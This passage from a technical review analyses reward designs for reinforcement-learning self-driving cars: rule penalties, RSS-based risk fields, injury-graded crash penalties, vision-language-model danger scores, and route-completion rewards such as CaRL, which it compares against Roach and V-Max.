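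A car can earn at most 1 point per step, so breaking a rule never gives a better immediate reward than standing still. It can still increase the total reward over a longer period, because a crashed car earns nothing for at least ten steps and avoiding a collision may be worth losing a point or two. Talamini and colleagues see this as an advantage of penalties over outright bans, since a car can overtake illegally if that is the only way to avoid a crash.

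This reward was compared with one in which all three rule weights were 0. The cars trained with rules crashed less and drove more slowly, at more similar speeds. The cars trained without rules were faster, but crashed cars temporarily blocked the road and kept the others from going as fast as they might have.

Talamini and colleagues then varied the number of cars from 10 to 80. As traffic grew, collisions kept rising without rules but stayed much lower with them. With rules, however, adding cars above a certain density no longer increased the total distance driven, because the roads were congested.

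Traffic never stopped completely under the rules, even though a stationary car incurs no penalty. However, the experiment tested all three rules together and always included the overtaking exception, so it can't show whether that exception helped. Testing the keep-right rule with and without the exception would have come much closer to answering the question about the parked van.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

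No one seems to have replicated the blocked-lane comparison as of late 2026. Bogdoll cites the 2025 paper *Balancing Progress and Safety* as confirmation of his approach. It found 21% fewer collisions with a hierarchical reward than with a simpler one. This supports his approach indirectly at best, because the hierarchical reward has fixed weights and therefore no exceptions to test.

Bogdoll also describes an experiment by Grundt and colleagues in which a car had to stop 2 to 15 metres before an obstacle. The car could observe only its speed and its distance from the obstacle, and it failed on slippery roads. It succeeded once it could also observe the road's friction, without a special case for rain in the reward. This suggests that designers should check whether the policy can observe a situation before they write a separate reward for it.

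A newer design switches rules on and off according to the scene. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a model that turns camera images and text into driving actions. Each rule scores +1 if the car obeys it, −1 if the car breaks it and 0 if it is inactive. The reward is the average score of the active rules, plus a small bonus for the share obeyed, minus a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did.

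Averaging makes the penalty for breaking a rule depend on how many rules are active. Excluding the bonus, a car that breaks one of two active rules scores 0 instead of 1, while a car that breaks one of ten scores 0.8. The same breach therefore lowers the score five times as much in the first scene, although it may be no more dangerous.

The imitation penalty could act as an implicit exception to the rule against crossing the line. If the expert drove round a parked van, a car that waits behind it loses points for departing from the expert's behaviour, and this loss may outweigh the penalty for crossing the line. This would work only for situations that appear in the expert's drives.

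Situation awareness can also make rules stricter. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the car within a corridor around its route and narrow the corridor when the scene is "fragile". They trained and tested in CARLA, including in rain and fog. Raising the weight on progress from 0.3 to 0.5 increased route completion by 2.1% but added 0.002 collisions per kilometre, an increase of at least a third over their full system. They tested the system with several parts removed one at a time, but did not test a fixed-width corridor.

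Narrowing the corridor in fog makes sense on an open road, but when a parked van blocks the lane, it would increase the penalty for the only way past, and the car might wait behind the van until the fog lifted.

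## Rewards that grade danger before a collision

A car that follows a lorry too closely usually doesn't crash. If its reward subtracts points only for collisions, tailgating earns as much as keeping a safe distance until the lorry brakes hard and the car hits it. Suppose tailgating causes a crash on 1 drive in 1,000 and a crash loses 100 points. The average loss is 0.1 points per drive, but there is a 37% chance that the car completes 1,000 drives without crashing, in which case it has never been penalised for tailgating.

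The value function can eventually fill this gap by learning to predict lower returns for the positions that tend to come before crashes, but this may take a great many crashes. A risk term penalises dangerous closeness or speed before any collision happens, which gives the car similar information on every drive. Subtracting 0.1 points for each drive spent tailgating has the same average effect as the rare 100-point penalty, without the noise. However, the designer needs a formula for detecting danger.

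Some recent reward functions still don't grade danger before a collision. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) subtracts 1 point for hitting another vehicle, as much as its time penalty takes away in 20 steps, and nothing for a near miss. Other reward functions in the CARLA research that Delavari and colleagues reviewed reward a safe time gap behind the vehicle ahead, or penalise the car when a pedestrian is inside a safety buffer.

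### Time to collision and the safe-distance rule

A common measure of danger is time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction:

TTC = gap / closing speed

A car 20 metres behind a vehicle that is 5 metres per second slower has a time to collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) uses TTC to penalise risky encounters between pairs of vehicles. Its formula sets a small positive minimum for the closing speed to avoid dividing by zero.

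TTC misses some obvious dangers. If one car follows another at a distance of 2 metres and both travel at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite. Yet the rear car would have almost no time to react if the front one braked.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a standard for checking self-driving cars. A car boxed in by traffic can't escape another car that swerves into it, so no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. RSS therefore requires that a car never cause an accident, which is the paper's mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care.

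For a car following another, RSS sets a minimum distance by assuming the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, fairly gently. The rear car needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration. The rear car brakes at b_min and the front car at b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that assuming the worst removes the need to estimate other drivers' intentions.

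### A reward in levels

RSS classifies a gap as safe or unsafe. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues turned it into a graded penalty within a complete driving reward. They arranged the objectives in levels, as in a rulebook, and gave level i the weight β^(i−1), with β = 0.25:

| Level | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Arriving, colliding or leaving the road | 50 |
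| L0 | Traffic rules | 1 |
| L1 | Progress along the route | 1 |
| L1* | Risk | Same level as progress |
| L2 | Lane position and desired speed | 0.25 |
| L3 | Comfort | 0.0625 |

When the car arrives, collides or leaves the road, only the terminal reward counts for that step. The collision penalty grows with v, the car's speed at impact in metres per second:

Penalty = 50 · (0.5 + 0.5 · v/6)

A car that crashes while barely moving loses 25 points, and one that crashes at its top speed of 6 metres per second loses 50. Braking therefore reduces the penalty even when a crash is unavoidable, whereas with a fixed penalty, braking at that stage would make no difference. The car always loses 50 points for leaving the road.

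The risk term uses a "risk field", a penalty that surrounds every other vehicle and obstacle and fades with distance:

P = [((|dx| − cx)/rx)^Px + ((|dy| − cy)/ry)^Py + 1]⁻⁴

Here dx and dy are the distances between the centres of the two vehicles, along and across the road. Subtracting cx and cy, half of the vehicles' combined length and width, gives the gaps between them. The desired clearances are rx and ry. For a car directly behind another, the penalty is 1 at contact, 1/16 at the desired clearance, and close to 0 beyond it.

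The exponents Px and Py are 2 or 4, depending on the encounter. Distance along the road gets the higher exponent when both vehicles travel the same way, and sideways distance gets it when they meet head-on or the car passes a stationary obstacle. (Read literally, the printed formula treats a sideways overlap as a large gap, so a car directly behind another would get almost no penalty. The calculations here count an overlap as a gap of zero, which is presumably the intention.)

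The reward combines two of these penalties with a weight of 0.5 each. The geometric one always uses a desired clearance of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres to the side. The dynamic one calculates the clearance from RSS, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 6 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the vehicle in front. Behind a leader at 4 metres per second, a car at 6 metres per second needs

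1.8 + 0.27 + 7.8²/8 − 4²/16 ≈ 8.7 metres

At 3 metres per second it needs

0.9 + 0.27 + 4.8²/8 − 4²/16 ≈ 3.1 metres

Halving the speed cuts the clearance by almost two-thirds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The effect on the penalty is larger still. With a gap of 5 metres, the dynamic penalty before weighting is as follows:

| Car's speed | Desired clearance | Penalty at a 5-metre gap |
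|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 3.1 m | Almost 0 |
| 4 m/s | 4.7 m | 0.04 |
| 5 m/s | 6.6 m | 0.31 |
| 6 m/s | 8.7 m | 0.66 |

By the same formula, the two cars at 30 metres per second would need about 79 metres between them.

The faster car may still score higher in any single step, since progress earns 1 point at 6 metres per second and half a point at 3. But a slower car would collect most of those extra points later on the route, whereas the faster car never recovers the points it loses to the risk penalty.

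For vehicles on crossing paths, Abouelazm and colleagues replace the dynamic field with a penalty based on time to collision (TTC). They draw a circle around each vehicle, assume that both accelerate towards each other, and calculate when the circles would touch. The penalty is 0 at 7 seconds or more, about 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. Only the most dangerous neighbour counts, so a car surrounded by traffic isn't penalised for every vehicle nearby.

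This risk term favours passing the parked van carefully. A car loses about 0.03 points per step if it leaves half a metre beside the van, and about 0.39 if it leaves a quarter of a metre. The term does little to stop a car from ramming the van after a long wait, because the approach is short and the term adds at most about a point per step to what the car loses by crashing.

### The test at junctions without traffic lights

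Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars with DQN in CARLA and tested them at three junctions not used in training. Each car used a front camera and a laser scanner, and chose a target speed and a position in the lane. A density of 1.0 means the scene held as many vehicles and obstacles as the scenario allowed.

They compared three versions of the reward. The first had only traffic rules and progress, the second added driving style and comfort, and the third added the risk term. All three kept the terminal rewards.

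| Density | Reward | Success | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | With style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | With risk term | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% |
| 0.75 | With style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | With risk term | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
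| 1.0 | With style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | With risk term | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The second and third versions differ only in the risk term, so comparing them best isolates its effect. The risk term lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points across the three densities. This seems to be the source of the paper's headline figure of 21%, although the relative drop is about 42%.

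The cars achieved this without slowing down much. Their average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 metres per second at the lowest density and fell from 2.91 to 2.78 at the highest. None of the cars trained with the risk term ran out of time.

At density 1.0, collisions fell by 23.9 percentage points, but departures from the road rose by 12.8, offsetting about half of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. That is doubtful, because leaving the road loses 50 points, at least as much as any collision, so the reward does not favor leaving the road to avoid one.

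A more likely explanation is that the risk term penalises danger from vehicles and obstacles well before a collision, while the car gets no comparable early penalty for approaching the road's edge. It loses at most 0.125 points per step for each lane width it drifts from the lane centre, then 50 points at once when it leaves the road. The impact-only penalty had the same problem with collisions. A graded penalty near the edge might fix this, but the experiment didn't include one.

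Even with the risk term, the cars collided in 39% of drives in the densest traffic, at an average speed of only about 10 km/h. The results don't separate collisions the car caused from those in which another vehicle hit it, a distinction central to RSS. The paper also doesn't state how many training runs each result represents.

The experiment also didn't test a plain TTC penalty or the geometric field alone. It is therefore good evidence that some kind of risk term helps at junctions, but it doesn't show that the more elaborate RSS calculation was necessary.

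### Penalties based on injury

Making the penalty depend on the severity of the crash is an older idea. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, applied it to emergencies in which a collision was between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds away. They trained two policies that could brake and steer. One lost a point for every person involved in a collision. The other lost the estimated probability of serious or fatal injury, which for a pedestrian hit at v km/h is

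P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

This gives about 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 57% at 80 km/h. For people in cars, the penalty grew with the fourth power of the sudden change in speed.

Both policies generally did better than braking in a straight line. The table shows the estimated risk of severe injury to pedestrians when the collision was half a second away:

| Initial speed | Straight-line braking | Fixed penalty | Injury-based penalty |
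|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.89% | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| 20 m/s | 5.40% | 2.46% | 1.09% |
| 30 m/s | 6.08% | 2.86% | 3.49% |

The injury-based penalty did better than the fixed penalty at the two lower speeds and worse at the highest, where the risk to car occupants was also slightly higher. It may have done worse there because the injury curve is nearly flat at very high speeds. A pedestrian hit at 108 km/h has a 94% risk by this formula, so braking a little before impact barely changes the penalty.

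The curve is also nearly flat at low speeds, so hitting a pedestrian at 10 km/h loses only 0.0025 points. This would be a serious problem in a reward for everyday driving. Porav and Newman's policies had no progress reward that could outweigh the penalty, but a car rewarded for reaching a destination might learn to nudge people out of its way. Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this by setting the penalty for any collision to at least half of the maximum.

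Later designs also grade severity. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *How to Brake?* (2025) applies a time-to-collision (TTC) penalty before impact and a penalty proportional to relative speed at impact. *BAP-SRL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability of a collision by the harm it would cause, so a likely minor collision and an unlikely severe one can receive the same penalty.

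### Whether a risk term changes the best policy

A risk term can help the car learn, but it can also change which policy is best. Only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, and an ordinary proximity penalty is not potential-based.

In the report's opening example, a clean pass round the van was worth 6.2 points. If the pass takes 20 steps with a quarter of a metre to spare, a penalty of 0.39 per step takes off about 7 points after discounting. Waiting then becomes the best policy, even for a car that steers precisely enough never to touch the van. With half a metre to spare, the total penalty is about 0.6 points, so passing remains the better choice.

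A potential-based version would have the same drawback as the solid-line penalty written as shaping. The car would regain the lost reward when it left the dangerous position, so without discounting, it would lose no more by tailgating for an hour than for a second.

A designer may want the risk term to change the best policy, because near misses frighten passengers and force other drivers to brake. A risk term can also replace a crash penalty too large to use in training. If a position carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash per step, a risk penalty of 0.3 per step has the same average effect there as adding 30,000 points to the crash penalty. Early in training, an agent that crashes constantly would lose those 30,000 points in every crash under the larger penalty, but at most about one point per step under the risk term. However, the formula may subtract the same 0.3 points in a position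 with no real danger.

A heavy risk penalty can still cause freezing. *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a simple racing game with obstacles on the track. The researchers raised the penalty for driving near or beyond the track's edge from 1 point per step to 200, a third of the penalty for hitting an obstacle. They also raised the reward for reaching new parts of the track from 1 to 1.4 points and allowed longer training drives.

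With PPO, the car left the track 5 times over 1,000 test drives, down from 721, and came close to the edge 3,177 times, down from 5,323. The car trained with DQN never left the track and came close to the edge only 42 times, but it did this by taking no action at any point in the test. A third algorithm's results barely changed. Wu and colleagues call their method reward shaping but don't discuss whether it preserves the best policy. They changed three things at once, so the gain with PPO may not come from the risk penalty alone.

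*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) limits the discouraging effect by multiplying the progress reward by a factor based on time to collision (TTC). The factor never falls below 0.1, so danger reduces the reward for progress without turning it into a penalty. The design still subtracts a separate penalty when a collision is very close.

### Danger scored by vision-language models

Distances and speeds leave out much of what a human driver notices. For example, a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one about to step into the road may be equally far from the car. Designers can instead train a neural network to estimate danger. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) uses a risk predictor that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Designers can also use a vision-language model, a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts.

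Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, use CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a sentence that describes it get similar embeddings. At each step, the reward compares an overhead image of the scene with two sentences:

R = ½ · similarity(image, ideal) − ½ · similarity(image, hazard)

The ideal sentence might be "no collisions occur" and the hazard sentence "the car is about to crash". When the scene differs enough from recent ones, a small vision-language model writes a new pair. If another vehicle is close behind the car, the ideal might be "Slow gently and maintain safe gap" and the hazard "Close tailgater risks rear-end crash".

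The full reward adds this score to a task reward, a small bonus based on a prediction of the next image, and a product of four factors for speed, lane position, heading and stability. If any one factor falls to zero, so does the product, which is why Wasif and colleagues describe it as a hard safety veto. However, a violation removes only this part of the reward, because the other terms are added separately.

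DriveMind succeeded in 97% of test drives in CARLA's Town 2, where it was trained. Without the comparison of images and sentences, success fell to 67%. Without the product of driving factors, it fell to 0%, and the car averaged 0.58 km/h. VLM-RL, an earlier design with fixed sentences, reached 93%. The difference between the two designs is within the variation between the three training runs, so writing new sentences for each scene added little.

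### Language-model warnings and target speed

*DriveVLM-RL* also starts with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road and the other describing two cars that have collided. It adds an object detector that checks the front camera for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals. If the detector finds any, a larger vision-language model uses the last few frames to describe the danger, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then compares the camera image with that description, and the result lowers or raises the overall safety score.

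The reward doesn't simply subtract points for danger. It uses the safety score S to set a target speed:

Target speed = maximum speed · (S + 0.1)/0.3

The target speed is zero for the most dangerous scenes, which score −0.1 or below, half the maximum at a score of 0.05, and the full maximum at 0.2 or above. The reward is higher the closer the car's speed is to the target, and it is multiplied by factors for lane position, heading and stability.

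With a target speed of zero, a car that has stopped correctly for a pedestrian earns close to the full reward. A direct penalty for danger would continue to reduce its reward after it stopped, because the scene still matches "a pedestrian is crossing".

However, the same mechanism may reward the car for waiting behind the parked van. When *DriveVLM-RL* scored a recording of a real car passing a stationary obstacle, the score turned negative as the car approached and recovered only after it had passed. A car that stayed behind the obstacle would keep a low target speed and could earn reward for standing still. The recording only illustrates the scores, so it doesn't show what a trained car would do.

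In the ten-route tests described earlier, *DriveVLM-RL* succeeded more often than VLM-RL but also had more collisions. Its collisions happened at an average of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL.

### Training without a collision penalty

*DriveVLM-RL*'s run without a collision penalty, described earlier, also tests whether the danger score alone can teach a car to avoid pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The table shows collisions during training, averaged over three runs:

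| Policy | Collisions with people on foot or two wheels | Recent drives with such a collision | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for smooth driving | 556 | 33% | 81% |
| Reward from fixed scene descriptions (VLM-RL) | 608 | 34% | 17% |
| The paper's own method | 476 | 27% | 23% |

The paper's method had the fewest collisions with people, but its total varied by about 176 between runs, more than twice its lead over the next policy. It still hit someone in more than a quarter of recent training drives, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the score alone gives enough guidance.

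In testing, the average impact speed was 0.69 km/h, compared with 4.59 km/h for VLM-RL and 3.91 km/h for the smooth-driving policy. This suggests that the car learned to brake before contact, though the speeds varied a lot between runs.

### Cost and misjudgement

Language models make training slow. DriveMind takes almost three seconds to write a new pair of sentences. It does this only about once in 100 steps, but it still accounts for about three-quarters of the average computing time per step. A million training steps took about 56 hours on two GPUs, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues ran up to 2 billion steps in 24 hours on one. Much of that gap probably comes from CARLA, which renders detailed scenes. The slowdown need not affect driving after training, because a trained policy can drive without its reward function. *DriveVLM-RL*, for example, removes all its vision-language models once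 training ends.

Misjudgements are a bigger concern, since the car learns from them. One version of the object detector missed a distant pedestrian and labelled a fire hydrant as a person. Detecting a car or lorry also doesn't trigger a call to the larger model, so a lorry on a collision course affects the reward only through the fixed sentences about car accidents.

In *DriveVLM-RL*'s tests, calling the larger model on every frame lowered the success rate from 57% to 30%. The model sometimes produced warnings that a vehicle might suddenly appear on a clear road, and the extra computation delayed the rewards. A smaller language model also lowered the success rate, to 43%, while one twice the standard size raised it only to 60%. Each variant had a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

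Neither system's scores have been shown to identify danger reliably on real roads. Wasif and colleagues applied DriveMind's reward to 10,000 real dash-cam scenes and found a spread of scores similar to that in CARLA. But the spread could be similar even if the model gave dangerous scenes high scores. A stronger test would check whether scenes that people consider dangerous get lower scores than safe ones.

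*DriveVLM-RL*'s driving also transferred poorly. In four CARLA towns not used for training, its average success rate was about 6%, compared with 14% for the smooth-driving policy. Its collisions were still the slowest, averaging about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h.

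## Rewards built on route completion, and simple against complex rewards

Risk terms and language-model scores add parts to rewards that often already have many. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue that adding parts this way hinders learning. Each extra part gives the car another way to earn points without driving well, and training can settle on one of those ways. Their alternative gives points only for completing the route, and every other part of the reward either reduces those points or ends the drive.

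They accept that complex rewards make learning easier at first, because the car gets useful feedback at nearly every step. But in CARLA that feedback usually comes from comparing the car's speed, position and heading with target values calculated by hand-written rules. If those rules are poor, the car earns less reward for driving better than they prescribe.

### Points for completing the route

At each step, the car's reward is

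r = RC · p₁ · p₂ · … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a soft rule and lower when it doesn't:

| What the car does | Factor |
|---|---|
| Drives on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Drifts sideways in its lane | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the marking |
| Speeds | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
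| Is on course to collide within a second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Brakes, accelerates or turns too sharply | 0.92 to 0.5 for the next 500 steps |

Major infractions end the drive. These are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the rest.

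For example, on a 1 km route with a 50 km/h limit and ten steps per second, every 10 metres is worth 1 point. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.39 metres per step and earns 0.139 points. At 54 km/h it covers 1.5 metres per step, but the speeding factor is 0.5, so it earns 0.075 points, just over half as much.

If the car crashes at 50 km/h, that step earns 0.139 − 1 = −0.861 points and the drive ends. A car that crashes halfway finishes with about 49 points and loses the chance to earn another 50.

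This reward fails the preference test of Knox and colleagues because a parked car gets 0, which is less than a car gets if it crashes halfway through every drive. The terminal penalty is deliberately small, though. An agent that crashes after 50 metres early in training has earned 5 points and lost 1, so moving is worthwhile almost from the start, and the reward avoids the usual cause of freezing.

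As with CIRL, most of the deterrent against crashing is the hidden penalty of losing future reward when the drive ends. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jaeger and colleagues used, a car cruising at 50 km/h on a long route has about 13.9 points of discounted future reward. A crash loses it that reward plus an explicit penalty of 1 point, or about 15 points in total. A near miss that halves its reward for 500 steps loses it about 7.

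### How a soft rule gives way

Suppose another vehicle pulls out in front of the car, and the only escape is to swerve into an empty oncoming lane for three seconds. The car earns no reward while in that lane, which loses it about 3.6 points after discounting. If the encounter also triggers the near-miss factor, the loss rises to about 8.7 points, still well below the 15 for a crash. On an empty road, the same swerve would lose 3.6 points and gain nothing. The car therefore has a reason to break the rule only when something worse would happen otherwise, and the designer doesn't need to build an emergency detector.

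The case of the parked van is similar. Driving in the oncoming lane earns nothing, but neither does waiting behind the van, so the car loses nothing by crossing. If passing takes four seconds, the rest of the route is worth about 9.3 points at the moment of crossing, while waiting behind a van that never moves is worth 0. A situation-aware reward produces this exception by lowering a penalty near the obstacle, but this reward produces it without any such adjustment.

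But a car that is earning no reward also has little reason to be careful. Passing the van scores better than waiting forever unless the chance of a crash is above 90%, because a crash takes only 1 point from a car that would otherwise get 0. Even waiting five seconds for an oncoming car to go by reduces the 9.3 points to 5.6, so passing the van immediately scores better as long as the risk of a crash is below about 36%. The near-miss factor would lower that threshold somewhat.

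Jaeger and colleagues left speed out of the reward, reasoning that the discount factor already creates urgency. In this example it creates far too much urgency. With γ = 0.999, the threshold for the five-second wait falls from 36% to about 5%.

The exception also applies in cases where a human would disapprove. Behind a tractor at 20 km/h, the car can expect about 5.6 points of discounted future reward. If it overtakes through the oncoming lane, it earns nothing for five seconds and can then expect 13.9 points, which are worth 8.4 when discounted to the moment it pulls out. To maximize its reward, it should therefore overtake, whether or not the line is solid. By the same calculation, it would stay behind anything faster than about 30 km/h. Jaeger and colleagues don't report how their cars behaved in either situation.

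### The comparison with Roach

Roach is a widely used CARLA planner from 2021, trained with PPO. Its reward sums terms for speed, position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt it for the newer version of CARLA's benchmark and improved its learning settings, which raised its driving score from 22 to 34. They then compared its reward with their own. The cars received accurate overhead views of their surroundings instead of camera images. The test had 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations.

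They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over each time it updates the network. The table gives the driving score, averaged over five training runs, with the variation between runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At 256 steps, Roach's reward wins by 13 points. At 1,024 it collapses, and the simple reward does better than either reward did before.

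The collapse came from a local optimum. On many routes the Roach cars didn't drive at all. A stationary car in the middle of its lane, pointing the right way, gets full reward for position and heading and loses only the speed reward. By the end of training, the cars had started to accelerate but could not yet steer.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that would otherwise help a policy escape such a trap. Batches four times as large also mean a quarter as many updates for the same amount of experience, so the cars trained with Roach's reward may have needed longer to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, since cars trained with the route-completion reward improved under the same change. A longer run with Roach's reward would show whether its cars were stuck or still learning.

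Cars trained with Roach's reward also learned to wait at green lights. The speed term rewards a car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Suppose a car gets 1 point per second for matching the target, and a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5. A car that never moves gets 30 of the 35 points available in each cycle, with no risk of a crash. Many of the trained cars eventually stopped waiting, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red one. The route-completion reward gives a car no points for waiting.

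Roach also ends a training drive when the car gets 3.5 metres away from the lane that its route planner chose. That is about one lane width, so a car that moved fully into the next lane to pass a van blocking its lane would end the drive, however safe the manoeuvre was.

This is good evidence that Roach's reward has traps, but weaker evidence that the simple reward produces better drivers. With each reward at its better batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, and the runs varied enough that a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

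### Thirty times more experience

The stronger claim is about scale. Large mini-batches let many simulators collect experience in parallel, so a reward that works with them can use far more of it. Jaeger and colleagues raised the mini-batch to 16,384 and the experience from 10 million steps to 300 million, which took a week on one server with eight GPUs. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. (The starting score is 31 here because the final design sees further and chooses its own lanes, which made learning harder at the smaller scale.)

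CaRL scored 64, slightly ahead of PlanT, a planner that learned by imitation and scored 62. PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, scored 73, but it receives information about each test scenario that a real car wouldn't have. CaRL mostly failed by missing motorway exits and by being hit from behind by cars that had run a red light. It trained in the same towns where it was tested, so the results don't show how it would drive in new ones.

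Roach scored 22 in this comparison, 42 points behind. Only part of that gap can be due to the reward, because the Roach cars also used their original learning settings and had a thirtieth of the experience. Nobody has reported training with Roach's reward for 300 million steps, with large or small batches, so we don't know how much the reward contributed.

"Simple" also needs some qualification, because the reward has five soft factors and six events that end a drive, more parts than many rewards that people call complex. Jaeger and colleagues say that it specifies what to do and not how to do it, yet one factor keeps the car near the lane centre. They included that factor because cars trained without it ignored the lanes. The reward differs from Roach's because it multiplies its parts together, so a stationary car, which makes zero progress, earns nothing for being well positioned.

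### Where adding the parts worked better

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, for 500 million steps. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Without a change to the reward, a car that had finished would have had no points left to lose, and in practice the cars drove aggressively to make quick progress. To prevent this, the researchers made 60 of the 100 available points a bonus for lasting the full 15 seconds without a serious infraction.

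With this change, a parked car collects 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the time collects about 50. The nuPlan version therefore passes the preference test that the CARLA version fails. By the indifference test, driving scores higher than parking only if the car completes more than about 21% of its drives, which is still a very low standard.

In another version, the cars earned separate points for progress, safe distance, speed and comfort, which the reward added together in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. It did best of all:

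| Planner | Score in replayed traffic | Score in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL with added terms | 93.9 | 93.1 |

The version with added terms had twice as much training, so the added terms may not account for all of the improvement. Still, PPO optimised this additive reward at large scale without getting stuck, which is evidence against any general rule that such rewards don't scale.

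In preliminary CARLA tests, the same kind of additive reward made driving worse. A stationary car scores perfectly on safe distance, speed and comfort, which carry 11/16 of the weight, so the reward encourages standing still. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the speed of the recorded human driver, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. Jaeger and colleagues think these two conditions get the cars past this problem early in training. So whether an additive reward causes freezing depends partly on whether the car is already moving at the start.

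### Safety, navigation and behaviour rewards

In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) compared three rewards, each containing the one before it. They used SAC, the algorithm that also rewards varied actions, and scenes from the Waymo dataset.

- The safety reward subtracts 1 point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light.
- The navigation reward also subtracts 0.6 points per step off the route and adds 0.2 for each step in which the car makes progress.
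- The behaviour reward adds up to 0.5 points per step for comfort and 0.3 for driving near the speed limit, and subtracts 0.6 for exceeding it.

(The printed speed term takes the larger of 1 and the car's speed as a fraction of the limit, which would pay the same at any legal speed. Charraut and colleagues presumably meant the smaller.)

| Measure | Safety | Navigation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
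| Scenes without a failure | 96.73% | 97.26% | 96.17% |
| Collisions | 2.21% | 1.76% | 2.47% |
| Off-road | 0.90% | 0.83% | 1.12% |
| Progress compared with the human driver | 79% | 165% | 200% |
| Comfort | 57.2 | 50.1 | 35.0 |
| Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Cars trained with the safety reward drove timidly and covered less ground than the human drivers had. They still collided slightly more often than cars trained with the navigation reward, which had the best overall score. The behaviour reward led to more progress and more collisions. It also produced the least comfortable driving, even though it was the only one that rewarded comfort. Charraut and colleagues suggest that the incentive to drive fast outweighed the comfort bonus.

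The cars trained on the safety reward still moved, even though a parked car loses nothing under that reward. Each scene in this experiment lasts nine seconds and replays the human driver's movements for the first second, so the cars are often already moving. The surrounding traffic is also a recording and doesn't brake for a car that stops, so standing still can lead to a collision. In traffic that reacts, the safety reward might well have produced parked cars.

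These results partly support the case for simple rewards. The middle reward beat the elaborate one, but it also beat the simplest one, and all three add their terms together. The algorithm may also matter. Jaeger and colleagues used PPO in a form that judges an action by adding up rewards over many later steps. They suspect that SAC, which builds each estimate from the estimate for the next step, would have more trouble with a reward that gives so little guidance, but they didn't test this.

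### What a driving network attends to

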